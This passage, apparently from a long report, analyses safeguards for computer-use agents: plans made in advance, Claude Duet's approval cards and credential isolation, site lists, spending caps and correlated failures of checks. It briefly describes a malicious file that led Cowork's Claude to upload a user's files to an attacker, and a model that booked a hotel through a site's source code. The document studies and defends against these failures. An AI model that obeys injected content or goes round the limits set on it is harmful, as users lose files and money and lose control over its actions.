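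The limits do not help when the agent takes the wrong branch. If it misreads "Not approved" as "Approved", the limits for sending apply, and the request goes through. Zingrillo and colleagues therefore have the planner ask the user about some conditions before it commits to a plan. For the invoice, it might ask the bookkeeper whether the manager has approved it, so that the agent does not have to read the status from the screen. In 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked necessary information, the planner asked before acting. But when a simulated user told the system to rely on the record on file, the planner stopped without completing any of the 11 tasks.

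### What blind planning costs

Foerster and colleagues report in their abstract that the system keeps up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves smaller models' performance by up to 19%. Both figures need context because the planned agents had more attempts than the unrestricted ones.

The 57% comes from 109 of OSWorld's short desktop tasks, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in one attempt without restrictions. When the system planned in advance, with the same model reading the screen, it completed 56.9% of them within five attempts but only 28.4% on the first. The first-attempt figure somewhat overstates the loss from planning in advance, since even the unrestricted agent would probably fail some of those tasks on a second try.

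The 19% is a relative improvement for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, from 24.4% to 29.0%. The planned version had three attempts, while the original had one. Both figures include 30 tasks that OSWorld automatically counts as successes. Without those tasks, the original completed 60 of 339 and the planned version completed 51 on its first attempt, so planning made the small model slightly worse with one attempt each.

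Success rates over repeated attempts are a poor guide to office work because the benchmark resets the computer before each attempt and counts a task as completed if any attempt succeeds. A bookkeeper cannot take back an invoice that the agent sent on a failed first attempt, so first-attempt rates are more relevant to consequential tasks.

Zingrillo and colleagues made a fairer comparison in October, allowing up to five attempts both with and without planning. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, in which agents can call software tools as well as click.

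| Model reading the screen | Planner | Unrestricted | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |

With single-shot planning, Sonnet 5 kept about three-quarters of its performance and Kimi K2.5 about three-fifths. UI-TARS, the small model, improved because GPT-5 took over its planning, and GPT-5 plans better without seeing the screen than UI-TARS does while seeing it.

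The effect varied greatly between programs. In the code editor VS Code, Sonnet 5 completed 18 of 23 tasks when it planned in advance, compared with 14 without restrictions. In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, it completed 14 of 47 when it planned in advance, compared with 35 without restrictions. A likely reason is that a code editor has the same settings on every computer, while the right change to a spreadsheet often depends on its contents.

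### The plan as something to review

A single-shot plan shows a reviewer every instruction the agent might carry out. The planner writes it before the agent reads the screen, so it cannot repeat a misreading, as the agent's later account of its work might. The user also approves it before the agent takes any screenshots, so none can go out of date while the agent waits for a reply.

Foerster and colleagues mention user approval as a benefit of their design but did not test it with people. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code, and roughly half of the function calls in a plan were for alternatives that a given run never used. A reviewer cannot tell in advance which calls those will be, because that depends on the perception model's output. Even a short plan can have many paths, since ten yes-or-no branches in a row give 1,024 combinations.

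A plan that the paper presents as a good example shows how easy it would be to miss a mistake. The user asked the agent to browse "the natural products database", meaning a section of the website that was already open. GPT-5's plan searches the site and, if the results do not look relevant, searches the web for other databases. One misjudgement about relevance would take the agent to the wrong website by a path the plan permits. Near the end, the plan has the perception model check whether the task is finished, then marks it as finished whatever the answer.

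Few people would find that error in a program of more than 200 lines, given that Microsoft's reviewers missed nearly half the errors in much more readable material. Each new plan for the same task would also need its own approval, because any two plans the planner wrote for a task shared, on average, only about 4% of their complete paths. A company could save and reuse an approved plan as long as the software the plan controls stays the same.

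Software could make the review easier by listing only the steps that send, pay or delete something, with the conditions that lead to each. The bookkeeper would then see that the agent will click "Send to customer" if the perception model classifies the invoice as approved by the manager, and could require a confirmation at that step. The confirmation would appear whenever the agent took the sending branch, even if the agent did not recognise the button as consequential. It would not appear if a click meant for "Save draft" landed on "Send to customer", so the software would also need to check the click's target or the resulting request.

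### Planning with named operations

A plan is shorter and safer if it can call the website's operations by name. The program would contain an instruction such as `save_draft(invoice 1042)` instead of a step that looks for a button. The agent then has no coordinates to get wrong, and the reviewer can see what the step does.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for four websites in WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Averaged over three models, the system completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. Agents that chose each step after seeing the previous result completed 55.1% using only the browser, and 66.7% when they could also use the named operations. Planning in advance therefore did not reduce performance here, though for one model it beat agents with the same operations by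 only 2.4 points.

The plans also leave models little to misread. In 616 of 627 runs, no model interpreted any website content while the program was running. One example program, which changes a user's biography on a forum, contains the username, the new text, a single update instruction and some error handling, so a reviewer could check it in seconds.

The researchers had to create the list of operations by hand for each site, and someone has to update it when the site changes. The forum's programming interface covered only a third of its tasks, so they wrote scripts that operate the browser for the rest. The system averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser-only agent, mostly because it writes and tests a program before it starts. This could be worth the effort for a company that performs the same few tasks every day on one invoicing system.

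### Which tasks a fixed plan suits

Planning in advance works best when the user's request determines the steps. "Change the payment terms on invoice 1042 to 30 days" is a good candidate, as is any routine that a company repeats in the same program. The plan can include conditions if the planner can foresee them.

Piet and colleagues sorted all 860 WebArena tasks by whether someone could write the program in advance. They judged that 81% needed only fixed instructions and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret content, for example to decide which reviews are negative. None needed a new plan partway through. This result is an upper limit because it assumes that every website offers a complete set of named operations. Benchmark requests are also clearer than many real ones.

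A fixed plan does not suit a request such as "read my emails and do everything they ask", because the emails determine the steps. It also works poorly when the agent has to explore. In the natural products example, the right page was in the drugs and medications category, which a planner that had never seen the site could hardly have guessed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) notes that choosing one step at a time is particularly useful for tasks that require gathering information before planning. Chow and colleagues would still use step-by-step agents for exploration, sites that change often, and work across many sites that nobody has prepared.

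Some systems combine the two approaches. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program from a map of the application made beforehand. If the program fails, another component looks at the screen and works step by step to repair the problem, and it may change the plan. This makes the agent more capable, but a user who approved the original plan has not approved the new steps, which the agent writes when the screen no longer matches the plan. For payments and messages, the agent should stop and show the user the revised plan before continuing.

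## Claude Duet: limiting sites, credentials and permitted actions

An agent following an approved plan can still click the wrong button. Developers can also limit what the agent can reach, so that a wrong click does less damage. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small-business owners, combines several such limits with a confirmation gate.

Anthropic opened a research preview of Duet on 21 October 2026, with a waitlist for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the agent monitors the user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning, and keeps working on tasks while the user is away.

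### A browser the user cannot watch

Anthropic describes Duet's safeguards in *Claude Duet Safety, Privacy, and Security*. Pogorelec (2026) summarises that document in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, as does 17802032796 (2026), a user of a Taiwanese programming forum, in *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案*.

Duet's browser runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine. The model controls it through a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing. The forum user reports that the model gets only the text of the page and any downloaded files, while the site's code and cookies stay on the virtual machine.

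This arrangement blocks some shortcuts. GPT-5.5 once booked a hotel by finding the reservation address in the site's source code, but Duet's model would never receive that code. The short list of commands does much less to limit the consequences of the model's actions, because the same click command can press "Save draft" or "Send to customer".

If the model works from page text alone, it doesn't have to read small labels in a picture. But page text can be incomplete or out of date, and a page may have two buttons labeled "Send".

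Users cannot yet watch Duet's browser or take control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). In Microsoft's pizza study, the live basket would have shown that the item was missing. A Duet user would have to open the restaurant's site separately and sign in to see the basket.

Duet also keeps passwords away from the model. When a website requires one, the user types it into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser. For connected apps, software outside the model's machine adds the sign-in token to each request, and the model receives only a placeholder. This prevents one kind of misreading. Operator mistyped keys when it copied them from screenshots, which an agent cannot do if it never handles them.

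Hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do after it signs in. 1Password, a password manager, offers a similar service for Claude: the user approves a request, and the software fills in the login directly. travis.media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* points out that Claude can then do whatever the account allows, including pressing a "delete account" button.

### Where the approval card gets its content

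Before Duet makes a payment, deletes something, signs a document or sends a potentially sensitive message, it shows the user an approval card. The card lists the action, the destination and the content, including every recipient. Payments and new accounts need approval each time, and the forum user notes that Duet has no "don't ask me again" setting for them.

A diagram from Anthropic, reproduced by Pogorelec, shows the approval card outside the model, where nothing the agent reads can answer it. A malicious web page therefore cannot approve a payment by telling the agent that the user has agreed. However, it is unclear from the published descriptions where the card's text comes from, and therefore whether the card can correct a misreading of the screen.

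For a connected app, the card can show the action accurately. For example, Duet can connect to the accounting program QuickBooks, and a request to send an invoice through that connection would specify the invoice and the recipient. Software could copy both onto the card, and the agent would have no button to misread. But the model still supplies the values, so if it misread a figure, the wrong figure would appear in both the request and the card.

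In the browser, software outside the model has to work out what a click will do. If that software relies on the model's description, the card has the same weakness as Operator's confirmations when the model misreads a button, even though the card is outside the model.

The machine running the browser has access to the live page, so it could instead fill in the card using the form and the element actually being clicked. The bookkeeper would then see "Send to customer" regardless of how the agent had read the screen.

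Duet's second check compares each action with what the user wants. Anthropic identifies this check as the auto mode classifier, which in its original design would have received only the coordinates of a click. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the version in the Chrome extension also has access to the latest screenshot, so it could detect that a click meant to save a draft is about to land on a Send button. But to do so it must read the screenshot correctly, as the agent must.

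17802032796 lists Anthropic's tests of Duet: normal tasks, tasks with injected instructions, tasks that tempted the agent to exceed its authority, and an outside firm's attempt to break into the system. Normal tasks might expose some misreadings by chance, but none of the listed tests was designed to cause them.

### Actions barred even with approval

Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account, even if the user approves. Such a ban makes sense if people approve most requests without much thought, and Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests. Under Anthropic's permissions guide, its Chrome extension may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files or messages, even with the user's permission. Duet may make purchases and create accounts if the user approves each one.

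A ban on an action works only if something recognises the action. Suppose an agent is banned from making transfers, and a bank's website completes a transfer with a button labelled "Continue". If the agent believes it is ordering a statement, it has no reason to think the ban applies. Blocking the bank's website altogether avoids this problem, because the blocking software needs only the site's address.

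### Limiting which sites the agent can open

Restricting navigation usually starts with a list of permitted or blocked sites. With a permitted-site list, the software checks each address before loading the page and refuses any that isn't listed. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a related control for coding agents, in which the user sets how much of the network a session can reach. Operator used a blocklist, which allows everything except named sites or categories. The blocklists in Anthropic's Chrome extension override the user's permissions, and an organisation can impose further limits.

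A permitted-site list gives better protection against a lost agent, since nobody has to foresee which sites it might end up on. But someone has to know in advance which sites the task requires. That is easy for a bookkeeper who uses the same invoicing program every day, and much harder for someone who wants an agent to find a cheap flight.

Separate sessions also limit the agent, because it may not be signed in to the sites it opens. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Cowork its own browser, which opens in a side panel of the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, nothing carries over from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* contrasts this with agents that work in a browser already connected to the user's email, work accounts and saved passwords.

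Users can sign in to a site by hand or import cookies (the small files that keep them signed in) from another browser. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* reports that Claude asks permission before it first acts on a site and that the browser blocks high-risk sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT similarly keeps the login process separate from the model's activity and checks the login page for signs of phishing.

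Suppose Cowork's agent misreads a link and opens the bookkeeper's webmail. If the bookkeeper has never signed in there with Cowork's browser, the agent reaches a login page and can't send anything. In a browser already signed in to the bookkeeper's accounts, the same click would open the inbox. Anthropic recommends running its Chrome extension, which works in the user's own browser, in a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

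### When the permitted site has both buttons

A site list confines an agent's wrong clicks to the permitted sites, but those sites often contain the task's most consequential buttons, and the list can't allow one action on a site while blocking another. The bookkeeper's agent needs access to the invoicing site, where "Save draft" and "Send to customer" are 40 pixels apart. Similarly, a mail provider's site lets the agent save a message or send it, and a bank's site may let it download a statement or pay a stranger.

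Anthropic learned a similar lesson from an attack on Cowork, which allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because it needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using only requests to permitted addresses. Anthropic concluded that permitting a site means permitting every function the agent can reach there. Its engineers added software that lets a request through only if it carries the token issued to that session.

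A company could narrow access to its invoicing site in the same way, by allowing requests that save drafts and refusing those that send invoices. Like the limits that Zingrillo and colleagues attached to each branch of a plan, this requires a reliable description of the site's operations. If the program sends invoices from a page with its own address, the company could block that page instead. That doesn't work when the save and send buttons are on the same page.

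### Restrictions that don't depend on the screen

The restrictions differ in whether they still work when the agent has misread the page.

| Restriction | What applies it | Does it depend on reading the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-site list | Browser or network software | No |
| Account that can save drafts but not send | Invoicing program | No |
| Limit on what a card can pay | Card provider | No, unless the agent supplied the limit |
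| File access without the right to delete | Operating software | No |
| Approval before consequential clicks | Whatever classifies the click | Yes, unless it uses the click's real target |
| Trained ban on certain actions | The agent's model | Yes |
| Blocklist of dangerous-looking controls | Image-matching software | Yes |

The last row describes part of InfraMind, an agent for the software that runs data centres. This software has controls that switch servers on and off, remove equipment and change settings, and a wrong click can interrupt a service or damage hardware. *InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text or other images, to block controls that are on a list of risky ones. It also prompts a human operator to confirm hazardous actions and uses a language model to assess the risk.

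The team had a good reason to identify controls by appearance. Industrial programs are often desktop applications whose screens have no web addresses, so a site list cannot separate a monitoring page from a page with a shutdown control. But Lin and colleagues observe that even human operators cannot tell what many icons in these programs do by looking at them. An image matcher has the same difficulty. If an update changes the shutdown icon, or the icon resembles a harmless one, the agent and the blocklist may both fail to recognize it.

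InfraMind reduces this risk by learning what the controls do. Before it performs real tasks, it explores a copy of the program in a virtual machine. It clicks each control it detects, compares the screens before and after, records what changed, and restores the machine to its earlier state. A company could use these records to build a blocklist based on what each button does. The system would still have to recognise the button by sight during a real task.

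An operator account with no right to switch off servers would protect the data centre even if the agent and the image matcher both failed, because the management software would refuse the command.

### Permissions, spending caps and undo

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access, so Anthropic argues that engineers should cap it. Limits on a model's environment determine what it can do, whereas training and classifiers only influence its tendencies.

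The argument applies well to misperception, because limiting what an agent can do works even when nobody knows why it failed. If the agent's account cannot send invoices, clicking "Send to customer" won't send one, whatever the reason for the click. In a similar example from Anthropic, a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

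However, permissions are often too coarse for this. An invoicing program may have one permission that covers creating, editing and sending invoices. Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third prevents the agent from deleting last year's accounts, but not from overwriting a correct figure with a misread one.

The companies behind the accounts can also set limits. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks AI agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers have given them. Duet makes such rules easier to apply because its browser identifies itself to websites. According to the forum user, Anthropic contacted some large sites before the launch so they could choose to refuse Duet's requests. An invoicing software supplier could go further and give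 identified agents a version without a Send button.

Spending caps limit the loss from a payment error, but a cap on each payment doesn't limit how many times an agent can pay. A confused agent can repeat an action many times, like the one that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. With a cap of $500 per payment, 27 payments could cost $13,500. A monthly cap of $2,000 would stop the agent after four $500 payments, and a single-use card would stop it after one.

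Duet pays with one-time virtual cards, which the forum user says are limited to a particular merchant and amount. If a user approves $120 for shoes and the agent accidentally adds socks, bringing the total to $135, the payment fails. But if the agent picks the wrong size at the same price, the payment goes through. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) likewise notes that an agent using a company card can stay within its spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority.

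The source of the limit also matters. If the agent misreads a bill for 1,300 as 7,300 and requests a card with a 7,300 limit, the overpayment will go through. A limit taken from the original purchase order would block it.

Undo limits the harm from an error only if someone notices the error in time. A company could hold outgoing invoices for an hour before its software sends them. But an agent that misread the screen would report only that it had saved a draft, so the invoicing program would have to notify the bookkeeper that an invoice is about to go out.

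InfraMind's exploration shows another limit, which is that restoring a virtual machine returns the program to its earlier state but wouldn't restart a real server that the program had switched off. Similarly, restoring the agent's computer wouldn't delete the customer's copy of an email the agent had sent.

Limits on message content can also reduce the harm from a mistake. Duet has a separate classifier that checks outgoing messages for sensitive information. It is meant to block passwords, full card and bank account numbers, and government identity numbers, even if the user asks Duet to send them. A message sent to the wrong person should therefore at least not include a card number. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can miss things, and an unfinished invoice would probably contain nothing for it to catch.

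### What the limits cost

Tighter limits make an agent less useful. When Claude runs code in an ordinary chat, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic describes the possible damage as minimal, but Claude has no access to the user's files there and no workspace that lasts between sessions. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and a startup failure in the virtual machine made the whole product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that interacts with the user outside the virtual machine and continued to run code inside it.

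Isolation can also make it harder for the people responsible for an agent to monitor it. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and the reason was that the isolation containing the agent also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

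In return for these limits, a company can ask its staff for fewer approvals. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a restricted workspace with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. If an agent's account can only draft invoices, a bookkeeper could let it work without approving each click. The bookkeeper would still have to send the invoices, but could do so in one batch from the invoicing program's own list of drafts, which shows the recipients and totals.

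## One payment task under each control: what risk remains

Suppose a bookkeeper gives an agent a scanned invoice for 1,300 from Northfield Paper and asks it to pay through the company's payment portal. The portal lists 12 unpaid invoices worth 48,000 in total. The agent has to select Northfield Paper's row, type the bank account number from the scan and click "Pay selected". It could misread the screen in several ways that an ordinary confirmation would not catch.

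| Misreading | Why an ordinary confirmation may fail | What would stop it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets one digit of the account number wrong. | The question repeats the wrong number. | Software compares the number with the company's own supplier record, which does not depend on the scan. |
| The agent selects the row for Northfield Printing. | Selecting a row needs no approval, and the final question still names Northfield Paper. | The approval request takes the supplier's name from the payment form, so the bookkeeper sees "Northfield Printing". |
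| The agent takes "Pay all" for "Pay selected". | The question mentions one invoice, and the bookkeeper wants to pay it. | The bank refuses to pay out more than 1,300, whichever button the agent pressed. |
| The agent clicks "Preview", but a dialog has just put "Submit payments" at that point. | The agent does not ask, because a preview is harmless. | The harness looks again just before the click and cancels it because the screen has changed. |

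Restricted navigation stops none of these errors, because they all happen on a site the agent needs. Approving a plan in advance doesn't stop them either, since "select Northfield Paper, enter the account number, pay the selected invoice" is the right plan in every case. SafeGround's repeated sampling might catch the wrong row or the wrong button if the model's clicks scatter between neighbouring targets. It can't catch the misread digit, because it measures uncertainty only about where to click. It also can't detect the dialog, which is missing from the screenshot.

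The format of the account number may help catch the misread digit. To check an IBAN, the format European banks use, software rearranges it into one long number and divides by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1. A single wrong digit changes that number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97, so the check always fails. An IBAN copied correctly from the wrong invoice would still pass, and American account numbers have no such common check.

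The wrong row is harder to catch early. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison) reproduces instructions that told OpenAI's agent to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. This spares the user many questions but gives the bookkeeper only one chance to notice the wrong supplier. The agent is unlikely to notice it. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a false value in the page structure at the first step of a longer task, the agents recovered at most 3% of the time.

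### What the approval request has to show

*The Verifiable Action Card* tested how much the content of an approval request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to save a transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a stranger. The reviewer approved a confirmation request based on the button's label, but refused when the paper's card showed the recipient and amount from the form behind the button.

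Across the paper's attack scenarios, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The reviewer was simulated, so the result shows that the card contained the necessary evidence but doesn't show that a busy bookkeeper would read it.

For the Northfield payment, such a card would expose the wrong supplier. It would help less with the wrong digit, because the form contains the number the agent typed. The card's software also compares the outgoing request with the details the user approved, but both would contain the same wrong number.

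The published algorithm stores only one recipient and one amount per form. If the portal's "Pay all" used a single form for all 12 payments, the card might show only one of them. The system also marks a payment as high-risk if the user's request did not include the amount. "Pay the attached invoice" does not include one, so every routine payment would carry a warning, and the bookkeeper would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

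### A simple model of residual risk

Three quantities determine how many harmful misreadings get past a confirmation gate:

- *q* is the share of payments in which the agent makes a harmful misreading.
- *a* is the chance that the gate fires when the agent has misread the screen.
- *b* is the chance that the reviewer then notices the error.

The gate stops a share *ab* of the errors, so

residual rate = *q*(1 − *ab*)

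The numbers below are illustrative.

| *q* | *a* | *b* | Residual rate | Wrong payments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 90% | 0.86% | About 9 |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 3.5% | 35 |
| 5% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% | 25 |

The last row represents a gate that the portal triggers before every payment, whether or not the agent recognises the button. Half of the errors still get through because the reviewer misses them.

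The 92% confirmation recall that OpenAI reported for Operator does not measure *a*, because OpenAI did not restrict the test to misread screens.

Similarly, *b* has to be measured on the errors that reach the reviewer. Suppose half of the agent's misreadings are wrong digits, which always trigger the gate but which the reviewer never notices. The other half are unexpected dialogs, which the reviewer would always notice if asked but which never trigger the gate. A company that tested the gate and the reviewer separately on all these errors would measure 50% for each and predict a residual rate of 3.75%. The actual rate would stay at 5%, because the reviewer would miss every error the gate sent for review.

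### When several controls fail together

A company that uses several controls might estimate the remaining risk by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the agent rechecks its own click, a second model examines the same screenshot, and the bookkeeper reads the agent's question. If each check misses 10% of harmful misreadings and the failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. With *q* at 5%, one payment in 20,000 goes wrong.

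Suppose instead that 8% of the misreadings come from screenshots so misleading that all three checks miss them. Each check also misses about 2% of the remaining misreadings, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. But together the checks now miss 8%, and one payment in 250 goes wrong, 80 times the earlier estimate. A fourth check based on the same screenshot would barely help, because it would miss the same 8%.

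Replacing the second model with a comparison against the company's supplier records, an independent source, reduces the risk considerably. If the comparison also misses 10% of the errors, but independently, the combined miss rate falls to about 0.8% and one payment in 2,500 goes wrong. The comparison is no more accurate than the second model, but it helps more because it fails in different cases.

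These rates are invented, but there is good evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. A more accurate second model may therefore add less protection than its own error rate suggests.

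Using a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) offers one reason. In its tasks, which included the card game Hanabi, some cases were hard for every model. This shared difficulty alone predicted that models would err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removed the errors specific to one model, but the shared difficulty remained. A blurred account number is probably similar, since any model that reads the scan will struggle with it.

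Shared errors are also hard to find afterwards. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for them by counting the contradictions that models share, but notes that a shared error leaves no contradiction if it is internally consistent. If the agent and the second model both consistently read a 3 as an 8, the company's logs will show that the two models agreed.

None of these studies tested models on screens, but results from Liu and colleagues' click guardrail show how misleading it can be to multiply the miss rates of two checks. Its image check missed 16.9% of wrong clicks on real screenshots, and its text check missed none of the dangerous clicks in a separate test with plain buttons. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of zero. But on the real screenshots, the text check caught only 34 of the roughly 132 wrong clicks that the image check had missed,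 so together they still missed 12.6% of all wrong clicks.

People who rely on the same screen can fail together too. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, as Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) recounts. According to the trial court's 2021 decision, all three people who approved the payment wrongly believed that one setting in the payment software would keep the principal from leaving the bank.

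### The size of the loss

A wrong payment of 1,300 and one of 48,000 count equally in the residual rate. A company can account for the amount by multiplying the rate by the average loss per error. Suppose the residual rate is 0.86%, and nine in ten of those errors send 1,300 to the wrong account. The tenth is a "Pay all" click, which sends 46,700 more than the bookkeeper intended. The average error costs 5,840, so the expected loss is about 50 per payment.

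If the bank refuses to pay out more than 1,300, the "Pay all" click has no effect and the expected loss falls to about 10, although the agent presses the wrong button as often as before. The cap doesn't stop the payment with the wrong digit, because its amount is correct.

A cap is much weaker if the agent can raise it. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* page describes a connector that lets Claude create virtual cards limited to one merchant or one use. The page also lists a tool for changing a card's spending limit. If the agent misreads 1,300 as 7,300 and the payment is declined, it may conclude that the limit is too low and raise it. Only the bookkeeper should have permission to raise the limit.

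Being able to reverse a payment also reduces the expected loss, but only if someone notices the error and the recipient cooperates. Citibank discovered its mistake the next morning and began sending recall notices that afternoon. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), recipients returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. An appeals court ruled for the bank in September 2022, more than two years after the transfer.

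The lenders had some reason to resist returning the money, since Revlon owed it to them, though it wasn't due until 2023. A "Pay all" error could lead to the same kind of dispute, because a supplier might keep the payment for an invoice the company was contesting.

### How the controls compare

A control can prevent a wrong action, detect it afterwards or limit the harm it does.

| Control | Does it need the agent's perception? | Interruptions | Effect |
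|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's confirmations | Yes, to recognise risky actions and describe them | One question per risky action | Prevents |
| Magentic-UI's log and browser view | The log does; the browser view does not | Constant watching, or minutes of review afterwards | Mostly detects |
| Scheduled checks (Zhou and colleagues) | Not to decide when to stop, but perhaps for what the user sees | One check every few steps | Detects |
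| Click guardrail (Liu and colleagues) | Not for the image check; yes for the text check | Blocked 11.2% of correct clicks in tests | Prevents |
| SafeGround | Yes | Depends on the limit; more at strict error levels | Prevents |
| Last-moment screen comparison (Xu) | No | Few on still pages, many on busy ones | Prevents |
| Single-shot plan | Yes, to find buttons and choose branches | One long review at the start | Prevents unplanned actions |
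| Duet's limits | Site blocks and card limits do not; trained bans do | None until the agent reaches a limit | Limits harm |

Frequent checks need not take up much of the total time. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, confirmations took an average of 32 seconds out of 247, or 13% of the task time, while the agent's work took 78%.

Site blocks, card limits and screen comparisons rarely interrupt anyone on a quiet page, and they work even if the agent has misread a button. However, none of them can catch a payment to Northfield Printing that the bookkeeper meant for Northfield Paper. Catching that error requires comparing what the bookkeeper intended with an accurate record of what the portal is about to do. An approval request built from the portal's own data lets the bookkeeper make that comparison, but it interrupts them once per payment.

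### Harm without a risky action

An agent can also do harm without taking any action that an approval gate would stop. Suppose the bookkeeper asks only how much the company owes Northfield Paper. The agent misreads 7,300 as 1,300 and reports that figure, so the bookkeeper underpays the supplier.

This kind of error could be common, because people often want agents to find information. In the first Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the 12 participants expected to use such an agent to gather information. The study's two information tasks also went wrong far more often than its shopping task. The user has to check the answer against its source to catch these errors.

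Private data can leak just as easily. If the agent opens the payroll page by mistake, the harness sends a screenshot of everyone's salary to the model, and cancelling the next click will not undo that. According to eWeek, Anthropic's support pages warn against using its browser agents for sensitive financial or medical information, or for other people's personal information. eWeek also reports that a login in Cowork's built-in browser can remain available to Claude in later sessions.

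Claude Duet checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive data, but only after the agent has seen the data. Pogorelec reports that disconnecting an app from Duet does not erase what Duet has already stored in memory. The company can protect the payroll page more reliably by giving the agent an account that cannot open it.

An approval gate could stop small, reversible errors, but it would take more time than it saved. Suppose an agent files 2,000 invoices a year and puts one in 50 in the wrong expense category. If each of the 40 mistakes takes two minutes to fix, the corrections take 80 minutes. Approving every invoice at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours.

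But the 40 mistakes could distort the company's accounts or tax return if nobody corrects them. The bookkeeper could instead check a random sample of invoices each month, and review the rest of a category whenever the sample includes an error in it.
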